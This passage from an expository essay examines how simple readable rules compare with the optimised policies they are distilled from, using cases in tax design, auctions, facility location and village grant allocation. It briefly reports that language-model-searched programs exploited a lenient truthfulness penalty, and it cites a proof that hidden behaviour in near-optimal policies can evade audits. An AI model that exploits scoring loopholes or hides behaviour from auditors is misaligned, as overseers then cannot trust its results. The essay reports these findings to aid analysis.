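| Cumulative emissions, carbon intensity, closeness to the tipping point | Optimised | No | 0.45% |

Every version hands the revenue back to households, so none of them shows what a tax without transfers would achieve.

The rule with fixed sharing sets the tax rate at −0.01 + 0.43E, where E is cumulative emissions in thousands of gigatonnes of carbon. The rate starts at roughly 35% and averages about 70% after 150 years. The oldest generations lose up to 5%, while people born near 2100 gain about 4.8%.

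When no generation is allowed to lose, the best rule that uses only emissions sets the tax at −0.186 + 0.225E. The tax is about 0.5% at the starting value of E, 0.851, and rises to about 17% when E reaches 1.6. The planner also chooses what share of the revenue goes to each age group. That freedom can't have lowered the welfare gain, since the planner could have kept the original shares. The fall in the welfare gain from 1.6% to 0.42% must therefore come from the requirement that no generation loses.

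Adding two variables to the tax rule raised the gain over no tax by only 0.03 percentage points, from 0.42 to 0.45, so the shorter rule keeps 93% of the longer rule's gain. Because the shorter rule is the longer one with two coefficients set to zero, the difference measures how much those variables add within this family of rules.

A curved or stepped tax might do much better than any linear one, so the 93% doesn't measure how the short rule would compare with an unrestricted policy. Kübler and colleagues suggest trying quadratic rules. They also suggest letting the revenue shares change with conditions, which could permit a higher tax at the start. The second idea looks more promising, because protecting every generation reduces welfare about 40 times as much as leaving out the two variables does.

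### Mechanisms written as code

Requiring a rule to be linear excludes many short policies that a person could easily read, such as "refund half the lowest bid". Language models can search a wider range by writing each candidate rule as a program. By 2026, researchers had applied this search to small simulated societies, including the river-cleaning game for which Gallego had language models write the players' programs. Two studies from 2025 compare programs with neural networks designed for the same job.

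Liu and colleagues ran their search both by return and by imitation. In one test, four people bid for two identical items, such as two garden plots in the village. The two highest bidders each get a plot and pay the third-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what a plot is worth to them. If there is no seller, the money is wasted unless the village returns it. Each person's refund can depend only on the other three bids, so that people still have no reason to lie. The refunds also can never add up to more than the payments. With bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two payments total 0.8 on average.

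Economists had already worked out by hand a rule that refunds half the lowest of the other three bids. The direct search scored each program by its average total refund. For the imitation search, Liu and colleagues first trained a neural network to set the refunds, then scored each program by how closely it matched the network. The last column below uses the economists' rule as the baseline.

| Mechanism | Average total refund | Retained advantage |
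|---|---|---|
| Rule made by hand | 0.494 | 0% |
| Program from direct search | 0.584 | 68% |
| Program from imitation | 0.592 | 74% |
| Neural network | 0.625 | 100% |

Imitation did slightly better, perhaps because the network supplies a target for every set of bids while the direct search gets only an average. But the programs differ by just 0.008, and each is the best that its search found, so luck could explain the difference. Both searches used DeepSeek-V3, a much weaker language model than those available at the end of 2026, so a current model might well find a program that performs closer to the network.

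In a second test, a seller offers one item to two bidders whose valuations are positively correlated. Both programs earned 0.3857, exactly as much as a well-known auction, and the network earned 0.3878. The programs therefore kept none of the network's advantage over that auction, but the advantage was only 0.0021.

The second test also showed that someone can read a simple program and still not know what bidders will pay. One program amounted to "don't sell to anyone who bids less than 0.5", yet it earned more than a standard program with the same rule. The difference came from the repair step, which runs after the program and sets prices so that bidders do best by bidding honestly. It set different prices for the two programs.

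In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for programs that place facilities, such as clinics, along a street. People report where they would like a clinic, and they may lie to pull one closer. A program's score is the average distance from people's preferred places to the nearest clinic, with some people counting more than others. The score gets a large penalty if anyone's average gain from lying exceeds a small threshold. The model writes new programs based on earlier ones. In one version, it also rewrites its own instructions when progress stalls.

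Thach and colleagues tested this version in 16 five-person settings, each combining a number of clinics with a pattern of preferred places. The programs' distances were clearly shorter than those of the better of two neural mechanisms in ten settings, practically equal in four and longer in two.

However, in seven of the ten cases where the programs did better, someone could gain slightly by lying, which was not true of that neural mechanism. In four of those seven, the program's average distance equalled the shortest possible for honest reports. The search had probably found the best placement for honest people, with gains from lying just small enough to avoid the penalty. Part of the programs' lead therefore comes from a score that ignores small gains from lying. In a stricter test, with the penalty threshold set to zero and random weights for the people, the programs still generally did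 better than the networks.

Thach and colleagues also read one of the winning programs, which places two clinics for five people. It divides the people into a left-hand and a right-hand group and puts a clinic at the weighted middle of each. The language model had described this only as a hybrid of "clustering and optimization". With the weights used in the test, the clinics always go to the first and fourth preferred places along the street, and nobody can gain by lying.

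With other weights, someone can gain by lying about their preferred position. Suppose six people prefer positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the first three count five times as much as the rest. If everyone is honest, the clinics go to 1 and 12, so the person at 10 is 2 away from the nearest one. If that person claims to prefer 11.5, they are grouped with the people on the right, and their weight moves that group's clinic to 11.5, which is 1.5 from their true position. The program had passed every test in its original setting, and Thach and colleagues found the flaw because they could read the code.

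## What does it mean when a successful rule acts differently from the optimiser?

Some of the rules described so far chose different actions from the policy they came from but earned as much or more. Zernikov's 2017 trading formula, for instance, was the least faithful of nine but earned more than the network it came from. Such a result has at least six possible explanations, and each makes a prediction that an analyst can check.

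| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Many policies are almost equally good | Disagreements have one-step losses near zero, and retrained networks disagree with each other in the same situations |
| The optimised policy's extra detail is noise from training | The detail changes from one training run to the next, and averaging it away doesn't lower the return |
| The optimised policy is flawed and the rule is better | The optimised policy earns more when it takes the rule's action |
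| The rule works through a different cause | Taking away some piece of information ruins the rule but hardly affects the optimised policy, or the reverse |
| The optimised policy's remaining lead is a model artefact | The lead disappears when someone corrects the simulator |
| The rule benefits from the same artefact | Both advantages shrink when someone corrects the simulator |

Several of these can be true of the same rule. In the village, the network's choice after a failed harvest might be better than the rule's, while its choice in the final year only exploits the end of the simulation.

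### Many policies can be almost equally good

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the Rashomon effect in a simulated taxi that has to finish five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They computed the best policy, recorded its action in every situation, and trained 100 networks to imitate it from different random starting points. Of these networks, 82 drove the taxi identically and always finished the five jobs.

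The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected each network's choices, and the ranking of the inputs differed across the 82 networks. Fuel, for instance, came second in some and third in others. The differences look modest, because the same five inputs fill the top five places in every ranking printed in the paper.

The differences were larger when Gross and colleagues made the task harder by giving five of the identical networks more jobs. With seven jobs, two of the five never finished, and the others finished in 18%, 94% and 100% of runs. With nine jobs, none of them finished, although the best possible policy always did. Complete agreement in the situations that arise during a normal run therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in a longer one, and a rule that describes a planner perfectly over ten years might describe it badly over fifteen.

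It can also be very hard to find out which of many equally good policies a network has learned. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves this with an artificial example. Each run goes down one of M branches at random. Every action earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Each of the M candidate policies takes an unusual action on one branch of its own and the ordinary action everywhere else.

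An auditor can ask what the policy would do in any situation, but each question reveals only whether the branch it tests is the unusual one. With M branches, the chance of identifying the policy after n questions and a final guess is at most (n + 1)/M. For 1,000 branches, a 90% chance of success takes at least 899 questions. If ten yes-or-no facts determine the branch, there are 1,024 branches, and twenty facts give more than a million. The audit takes even longer if the policy randomises and its unusual behaviour is only a small shift in the probabilities.

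A rule that always took the ordinary action would earn exactly as much as any of these policies and would choose the same action on 999 branches out of 1,000. But the remaining branch might be the one that contains a particular group of people, and a spot check would probably miss it.

This difficulty arises only when the policies differ in a few hidden situations. Suppose instead that 1,024 policies differ in the same ten known situations, each with a different combination of yes-or-no actions. Ten questions would then be enough to identify any one of them. Shihab and colleagues stress that the difficulty depends on the differences being few and hidden, and their tests include cases with a huge number of near-equal policies that are easy to tell apart.

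### Students that do well without copying

Engineers often use knowledge distillation, which means training a "student" network to copy a "teacher" network, usually to get a smaller one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely students match their teachers, mainly in image recognition. In one experiment, the student had the same design and size as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of new images.

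The student was at first more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers gave it more images to copy from, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. A perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as the teacher, so a student can be more accurate only if it sometimes disagrees with the teacher.

Closer copying did raise accuracy when the teacher was a combination of three networks, which was much more accurate than a single network trained alone. Agreement with the teacher is therefore most likely to be a poor guide to the student's performance when the teacher isn't much better than the student could be on its own.

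Much of the disagreement came from the training procedure. In a test with smaller networks, the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's trained weights. When a quarter of the mixture came from the teacher, the trained student still often disagreed with it, but at three eighths, agreement was nearly 100%. A rule can likewise differ from its teacher only because the copying went wrong. VIPER's tree failed on XOR, although a tree of the same size could have matched the teacher almost perfectly.

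High agreement can be misleading too, because any two competent models will often agree even if neither was trained to copy the other. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, they must agree at least 70% of the time. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to copy an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

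Researchers who distil a planner could use the same control by fitting a second rule to a planner trained from a different random start. If both rules match the original planner equally well, their match with it reflects the task more than anything particular to that planner.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%. But in mathematics, students that gave the teacher's answers more often did not reliably score higher, and some successful students didn't follow the teacher's reasoning. The paper measured similarity of reasoning by counting shared word sequences, so a student that made the same argument in different words would look unfaithful.

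### Rules that overtake their teacher

Garrido-Merchán's work on KeyDoor, the puzzle with a key and a locked door, shows a rule list improving on the flawed network it was copied from. Fifteen of the networks trained for only about 299,000 steps, while those allowed to finish needed 369,000 to 451,000. However, rule lists copied from the unfinished networks did worse than the networks in 10 of the 15 cases.

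Garrido-Merchán then edited the lists automatically. Each edit added a clause, removed one or changed the order. The program computed the exact return of the edited list and kept the edit only if the return rose by at least a set amount. This meant the return could never fall and the process had to stop eventually. However, it could stop at a list that only several edits made at once would improve.

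No list needed more than two accepted edits. After editing, the lists beat the networks in all 15 cases, by a mean margin of 0.100. Fourteen lists reached the best possible return, 0.812, and the other reached 0.811.

For three of the lists, Garrido-Merchán also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find the fault. Claude traced it to the clause that sends the agent to the key. The clause didn't apply next to the door, so an agent standing at the locked door without a key never went to fetch one. Claude wrote four edits for the three lists. All four passed the same test and brought every list to the best possible return. The automatic search had evaluated between 57 and 98 candidates to bring each of these lists to the same return.

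We can learn little from the 15-out-of-15 result about how rules compare with well-trained networks. Unedited rules copied from the fully trained networks also beat those networks in all 15 cases, but by only 0.038.

The edited rules explain how to solve the puzzle: fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. They explain the unfinished networks poorly, agreeing with them in only about 71% of situations. Editing raised the rules' disagreement with the networks' most likely actions from 29% to 32%. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes the edited list as a repaired program rather than a faithful copy.

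The rules and the unfinished networks also seem to succeed in different ways. The networks choose partly at random and earned about 0.71, but would have earned only about 0.24 if they had always taken their most likely action. About two thirds of their return therefore depended on randomness, probably because random moves freed the agent when its most likely action would have kept it stuck. The rule lists have no randomness, so reading them alone would not reveal that it helped the networks and was not just noise from training.

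### Five tests

An analyst can use the following tests to work out why a rule and an optimised policy differ.

1. Group their disagreements by type of situation, then multiply how often each type occurs by its average one-step loss. This shows which disagreements account for the gap in return.
2. Leave the optimised policy in charge, but make it take the rule's action in one type of situation. If its return rises, its own choice there was a mistake.
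3. Train the optimised policy again from ten or more random starts. If a detail varies while the return stays the same, it is either noise or a choice between equally good actions. If it recurs every time, the simulator probably rewards it, but it may still be an artefact.
4. Change one assumption in the simulator, retrain the optimised policy and see whose advantage falls.
5. Remove one clause of the rule at a time, or scramble the information it uses, as McKee and colleagues' control planners did by ignoring people's choices. Then scramble the same information for the optimised policy. If only one of them suffers, they work through different causes.

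Swapping one type of situation at a time can mislead when choices depend on each other, as the choices for the two weeks did in the outbreak example. The analyst should therefore also swap related situations together.

### The tests applied to the village

In the village, the rule gives 40 coins to the poorest household and 20 to each of the others. Equal shares return 2,000 meals, the rule 2,450, and the network 2,600. We count the rule and the network as disagreeing in any year when at least five coins would have to move to turn one division into the other. In this invented case, they disagree in three years out of four on average, so action fidelity is only 25%, although the rule keeps 75% of the network's advantage over equal shares (450 of 600 extra meals).

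The table groups the disagreements by situation. Its last column shows the network's return when it takes the rule's action in that situation and follows its own policy in all others.

| Situation | Years per run | One-step loss each time | Total loss | Network's return after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two households are almost equally poor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Final year | 1 | 110 | 110 | 2,492 |
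| One household's harvest has failed | 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 2,548 |
| All four harvests are good | 2 | −10 | −20 | 2,615 |

The losses add up to the full gap of 150 meals. More than half of the disagreements concern households that are almost equally poor, and these cause no loss. In good years, the network does better when it takes the rule's action instead of its own.

The villagers now train nine more networks, which all return about 2,600. When two households are almost equally poor, six of the ten networks favour one of them and four favour the other, so this is a choice between near-equal policies. In good years, the networks divide the coins in ten different ways with no common pattern, which suggests noise. But all ten give at least 55 coins to a household whose harvest has failed and direct the final year's coins towards households that buy food instead of seed.

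Retraining can't show whether those two shared habits would help a real village. The final-year habit may only exploit the end of the simulation, so the villagers change the score to include the meals that the last seed would produce. Under the new score, equal shares return 2,150 meals, the rule returns 2,620 and the original network returns 2,630. The network's lead over the rule has shrunk from 150 meals to 10.

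That network was trained under the old score, so a fair comparison needs one retrained under the new score, which returns 2,660. The rule keeps 470 of the retrained network's 510 extra meals, or 92%. Most of the original network's lead over the rule was an artefact of the model.

The villagers next check why the rule works. If they give the 40 coins to a household chosen at random, the rule's return falls from 2,620 to 2,170. If they shuffle the harvest figures among the households before entering them into the retrained network, the network's return falls from 2,660 to 2,190. Both policies lose more than nine tenths of their advantage, so both depend mainly on matching the grants to the harvests.

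Finally, the villagers look for an artefact that both policies share. The simulated households have always sown all their seed, but a real household might leave a field unsown to qualify for a larger grant. Once the simulator allows this, returns fall to 2,440 for the rule and 2,490 for another retrained network. Equal shares still return 2,150, because leaving a field unsown gains a household nothing when everyone receives the same amount.

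The rule has now lost 180 of its 470 extra meals, or 38%, but its retained advantage has fallen only from 92% to 85%. Comparing the rule with the network barely reveals the problem because both benefited from the same mistake.

The rule works in the corrected simulator, though less well than it first seemed. It captures the main reason the network works but misses the network's response to failed harvests. A second clause could give 60 coins to any household whose harvest fails completely. If fields always get sown, this should recover about 60 meals and bring the rule's total to 2,680 meals, slightly above the network's. But the clause would also make it more tempting to leave a field unsown, so the villagers should test it in the simulator that allows this.

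### Does a different rule misdescribe the policy?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a simplified explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected by a decision usually can't tell whether it is in that 10%.

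Even a rule that always agreed with the optimiser might do so for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple formula that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula could use race to approximate a score based only on age and criminal history. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS is based only on those two factors, and suggests calling such approximations summaries of a model's predictions instead of explanations.

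Liu and colleagues, who designed FIPE to reward agreement, make the same objection in reinforcement learning. When an extracted tree chooses a different action from the agent, the tree can't explain what the agent did. They report that an existing method explained the agent's actions successfully only about 40% of the time in a StarCraft II battle between two weak units and one strong one. They also accept that matching actions don't prove that two systems work the same way inside.

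This objection is strong if the village keeps the network and uses the rule to explain its decisions. Suppose the network gives a household 15 coins, and an official explains that everyone except the poorest household gets 20. The explanation is false. The official could avoid this mistake by checking that the rule and the network agree before citing the rule, but the rule might still give the wrong reason when they agree.

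If the village adopts the rule instead, the network no longer makes decisions that the rule could describe wrongly, and the rule's text is a complete account of how the village divides its coins. The rule has to be good for the village, but it doesn't have to resemble the network it was based on.

This reply fits Rudin's own recommendation to replace unreadable models with readable ones where possible. Rudin accepts that an unreadable model can help during research, for example by showing what performance is achievable. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Another program found the list directly from the data, without copying COMPAS.

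Rudin also proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. For a social planner, that would mean publishing the return of the best known simple rule.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from predictions based on tables of meaningful variables, so it is unclear how often a readable planner can match an unreadable one. Kohler and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible, since their more readable policies didn't always score lower.

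### Two claims that need different evidence

The claim that a rule works is separate from the claim that it explains why the optimiser's policy works. To support the first, researchers need to compare the rule's return with that of a sensible baseline, preferably in more than one simulator and then with people. This comparison doesn't need to include the optimised policy. To support the second, they need to change the optimised policy or its inputs and measure the effect on its return.

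People can easily confuse evidence for the rule with evidence for the optimiser. A government might defend a tax rule by saying that an advanced optimiser discovered it, even though the rule acts differently from the optimiser in a third of cases. Tests of the optimiser would then provide little evidence for the rule, particularly if those differences cause large one-step losses. A successful trial of the rule also wouldn't show that the optimiser is safe to use.

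The trials with people in Koster and colleagues' shared-resource game are good evidence that the one-line rule works. The researchers' test with false pool sizes showed that the planner responds to pool size, but it didn't measure how much of the planner's surplus depends on that response. They could measure this by running whole games in which the planner receives a false pool size and seeing how much less the groups earn.

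## Does a rule's simulated advantage carry over to real populations, and who bears the loss?

In the last version of the village simulator, where households could leave fields unsown, the rule kept 85% of the network's advantage over equal shares. But the returns for the rule, the network and equal shares all come from that simulator, which may still be wrong about real households.

### The same model scores both policies

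Suppose the simulator overestimates each policy's return by some number of meals. The loss from using the rule in the real village is then

real loss = simulated loss − (overestimate for the network − overestimate for the rule).

The simulated loss is 50 meals. The rule will beat the network in reality if the simulator overstates the network's performance by over 50 meals more than it overstates the rule's. The table shows four possible outcomes for the real village.

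| | Equal shares | Rule | Network | Retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 2,150 | 2,440 | 2,490 | 85% |
| Both overestimated equally | 2,150 | 2,340 | 2,390 | 79% |
| Network overestimated more | 2,150 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 167% |
| Rule overestimated more | 2,150 | 2,200 | 2,450 | 17% |
| Both worse than equal shares | 2,150 | 2,100 | 2,090 | 83% |

The network might do worse than expected because it relies on exact harvest figures and real households report only rough ones. The rule might do worse because households learn how to qualify as the poorest, which is harder under a network they can't predict. Both policies harm the village in the last row, but the ratio is almost the same as in the simulator because it divides one negative number by another.

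The simulator may overestimate the network more than the rule, because an optimiser picks whatever scores highest and so tends to pick policies whose scores are too high. Suppose many policies would all actually return 2,400 meals, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The best of ten policies will appear to return about 2,477 meals on average, and the best of a thousand about 2,562. The 85-meal difference is entirely simulator error. Similar policies usually share errors, so the real effect is likely to be smaller. A rule with one or two adjustable numbers gives a search less room to exploit errors, but its score is also inflated if an analyst tuned those numbers in the same simulator.

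### A tax planner that learns alongside its taxpayers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2020) is the best-known attempt to apply a tax policy optimised in a simulator to people. In the simulator, four workers on a grid gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. Each run has ten tax periods. A neural network sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the workers share the revenue equally at the end.

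The workers are also neural networks, which learn to earn as much as possible after tax for as little labour as possible. The planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The workers first learn without taxes, because heavy random taxes early in training could teach them that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues then introduce taxes, gradually raising the maximum rate from 10% to 100% while the planner and the workers keep learning.

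The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate on an extra coin at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z)).

G(z) measures how much society values an extra coin for people who earn more than z, and α(z) depends on how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly income responds to tax. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.5, the tax rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate falls to 23%.

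The network scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Its score was therefore roughly 31% above the untaxed economy's, while the formula's was roughly 13% above, or about two fifths of the network's advantage. Zheng and colleagues also tried planners that set taxes by a weighted sum of what they observed, and these did much worse than the formula.

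The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by moving income between periods. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins in a period and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only 60. This was worthwhile under both the network's schedule and the Saez formula because both had lower rates on some high incomes. The 16% gain already accounts for the avoidance, since workers were doing it when the planner's score was measured.

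In a revised version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported gains over the Saez formula of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. These gains are lower than in the earlier version, probably partly because the baseline was stronger. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3, which the revised version used. The training also changed, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

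The revised version adds that the workers' tax avoidance did not appear under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The workers could shift income between periods but not hide it, so the simulation omits tax evasion.

### What happened with human participants

The 2020 experiments used a simpler policy than the network that achieved the 16% gain. Zheng and colleagues picked one effective schedule from their simulations, a table of seven tax rates called "Camelback" after its two humps. It taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the baselines did. The network could change its rates every period, but the experiment appears to have used the same table throughout. The researchers didn't retrain the policy for people, but they divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

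The experiment compared Camelback with three baselines: no taxes, the 2018 US federal rates and the average rates that the Saez formula had set in simulation. Groups of four US-based participants, recruited online, played five-minute games under all four tax systems in random order. They earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their after-tax income and labour.

| | First batch | Second batch |
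|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 51 of 57 | 60 of 68 |
| Measure | Equality × productivity | Welfare, with more weight on the poor |
| Camelback against no taxes | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Camelback against US federal rates | Competitive | Significantly better |
| Camelback against Saez | Competitive | Significantly better |

The simulated lead over Saez on equality and productivity therefore did not clearly carry over to real people. The second batch is more favourable, but it used a different measure, which gives someone with 100 coins three times the weight of someone with 300.

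Zheng and colleagues describe Camelback's performance in simulation only as competitive with Saez, so the fixed table may have lost much of the network's lead before any person played under it. The human result therefore does not establish that the simulator overstated the gain by 16%. To separate the loss from simplifying the policy from any loss in moving to human players, they would need to report the simulated returns of the network, Camelback and the Saez averages next to the human results.

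Zheng and colleagues also removed trading from the human game because they couldn't find an interface that people could use easily. Trade was one source of the network's lead in the simulator. Under the Saez formula, the most skilled worker gathered more materials personally and bought fewer from the others, which left poorer workers with less income. Without trade, the network's tax could not gain this advantage in the human game. Participants also blocked one another's access to materials and trapped people in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

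The statistics also call for some caution. The researchers excluded games with total income below 1,000 coins, mainly to remove connection failures and inactive players. If a tax discourages work, this could also exclude some of its worst results. In the first batch, they compared taxes participant by participant, although all four players in a game share the same equality and productivity. Treating those players as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is. The second batch used a sounder comparison between whole groups, but its 68 games came from only about 17 groups, each playing four games.

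The revised version's results come from simulations alone, and Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real economies. They also report an apparent trade-off between a tax's simplicity and the welfare it achieves, but leave measuring it to future work.

### The Lucas critique

People base their decisions partly on what they expect a policy to do, so a relationship found in past data may not hold under a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas set out this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976.

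One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end next year buy now what they would have bought later, while firms that expect it to last have little reason to hurry. In Lucas's rough calculation, if firms know the credit is available about one year in six, switching it on raises investment around 4.5 times as much as a forecast that treats it as permanent would predict.

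Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, simulated a government that finds the best way to vary an investment tax credit, assuming that firms will go on investing as before. Firms adjust to the new policy, so the government re-estimates their behaviour and finds a new best policy, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance then got worse, and the process settled on a policy clearly inferior to never changing the credit. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

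Whenever the process settled on a policy, Kydland and Prescott found a simple linear rule that did better, usually by a lot. They recommend simple, easily understood rules so that everyone can tell when a government departs from them. Their rules succeeded in a model economy whose firms predict policy correctly. This is evidence about how such foresight affects a policy, but the rules were not tested on real firms.

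Scoring a distilled rule with households that learned under the network repeats the government's mistake. Zheng and colleagues say that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers adapt as the policy changes. This answers the objection for the choices that the simulator includes, but real workers have others, such as hiding income or leaving the country. Virtual players fitted to past behaviour are more exposed to the critique, although rules developed with them worked with real people in the shared-resource and network games.

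### Publishing the rule

People can see exactly where a published rule's thresholds are. Suppose a village household expects 31 sacks of grain and its poorest neighbour expects 30. If the household leaves unsown a strip that would yield two sacks, it becomes the poorest and receives 40 coins instead of 20. At three coins a sack, it gives up six coins to gain 20. Under a rule that pays one extra coin for each sack below a fixed target, leaving the strip unsown would gain the household only two coins, so it would be unprofitable.

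The form of a rule therefore affects how easily people can exploit it. Turning a smooth network into a decision tree may give people a new way to game the rule, because the tree has abrupt thresholds.

Colombia's experience shows that officials, as well as applicants, can exploit eligibility thresholds. The government used a poverty score to decide who could receive health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility cut-off, around the time local officials received the formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which points to political motives. The evidence rests on timing rather than an experiment, but a jump exactly at the cut-off is hard to explain by real changes in poverty.

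Designers can allow for such responses. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimate how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour that a rule uses, then look for a rule that still works once people have responded. In a large field experiment in Kenya, their rules outperformed ones fitted in the standard way. Designers therefore have a defence against gaming besides secrecy, but a simulator can help them find a robust rule only if the simulated people can game the rule and find it realistically hard to do so.

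Understanding a policy also helps people respond in the ways its designers want. In Abeler and Jäger's experiment (*Complex Tax Incentives*, 2015), participants worked for pay under either a simple or a complex tax system with identical financial incentives. When new taxes were introduced, people in the complex system underreacted, and some ignored the taxes entirely. Those with lower cognitive ability underreacted more.

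The simulated benefit of a carbon tax meant to reduce fuel use depends on people noticing what fuel now costs them. Simulated households trained for millions of steps may respond to a network's unreadable tax schedule far better than real households would. In a real population, a readable rule could therefore come closer to its simulated return than the network does. But people who understand the rule can also avoid the tax more easily, so a trial has to measure which response is larger.

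### Averages hide who loses

A rule that keeps 85% of the overall advantage may not keep 85% of each person's. Suppose three village households take turns leaving a field unsown. Household D, which has the worst land, then seldom counts as the poorest, so it usually receives 20 coins instead of the 25 it would get under equal shares. The table shows the simulated meals for each household.

| Household | Equal shares | Rule | Network |
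|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 720 | 660 |
| B | 600 | 700 | 640 |
| C | 500 | 640 | 600 |
| D | 400 | 380 | 590 |
| Total | 2,150 | 2,440 | 2,490 |

When the rule replaces the network, the village loses only 50 meals overall, but household D loses 210 while the others gain 160 between them. D is also worse off than it was under the original policy of equal shares. Much the same can happen to whole regions. In simulation, the readable pandemic policies raised federal welfare, but 18 of the 51 jurisdictions gained nothing.

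### When simplicity costs both efficiency and equity

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, some other rule would both perform better than a simple rule and be fairer. This contradicts the common expectation that a simple rule sacrifices some performance for fairness.

The proof assumes a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits as many as there are places. It defines efficiency as the average value of the people admitted, and equity as the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group.

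- An applicant's value depends on their characteristics and not on their group.
- The more valuable a set of characteristics, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- Every combination of characteristics occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts applicants by fixing some characteristics and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. Everyone sorted together gets the same score, which is their true average value.
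- At least one of these sets contains applicants of different value.

In an invented example, a town has 50 training places for 200 applicants, half from a prosperous valley and half from a poorer hill district. How much an applicant benefits from a place depends on whether they have a school certificate and work experience.

| Certificate | Experience | Benefit | Valley applicants | Hill applicants |
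|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 48 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| No | No | 1 | 12 | 48 |

The simple rule uses only certificates, so the 100 people who have one are tied, and it selects 50 of them by lot. The next table compares it with three alternatives, which also settle ties by lot.

| Who goes first | Average benefit | Share from the hills |
|---|---|---|
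| Anyone with a certificate | 8.00 | 28% |
| Hill applicants with both, then anyone else with a certificate | 8.27 | 38% |
| Valley applicants with a certificate | 8.33 | 0% |
| Anyone with both | 10.00 | 20% |

Letting the 12 hill applicants with both qualifications go first improves both efficiency and equity. The simple rule did not use their experience, so they had to enter a lottery with less suitable people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem states that every simple rule that meets the assumptions can be improved in this way. The better rule is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

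Their second theorem concerns the incentive to discriminate. Among certificate holders, the average benefit is 8.33 for valley applicants and 7.14 for hill applicants, because fewer of the hill applicants have experience. An official who can't see experience can therefore raise the average benefit by favouring valley applicants, which in this example leaves no places for hill applicants. If the official could see both qualifications, knowing an applicant's district would add no useful information.

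Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

The theorem doesn't imply that the original, complicated policy is fairer than the simple rule. Ranking applicants by both qualifications produces the highest benefit but gives hill applicants a smaller share of the places than the simple rule does. Even if they won every tie, they would get only 24%. In Koster and colleagues' results with people, the one-line rule also left players more equal than the planner did.

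The better rule may not be hard to read. It adds one clause, "Hill applicants with both qualifications go first", although it no longer counts as simple under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition. The rule uses the applicant's district, so this kind of improvement may be unavailable where the law forbids using group membership.

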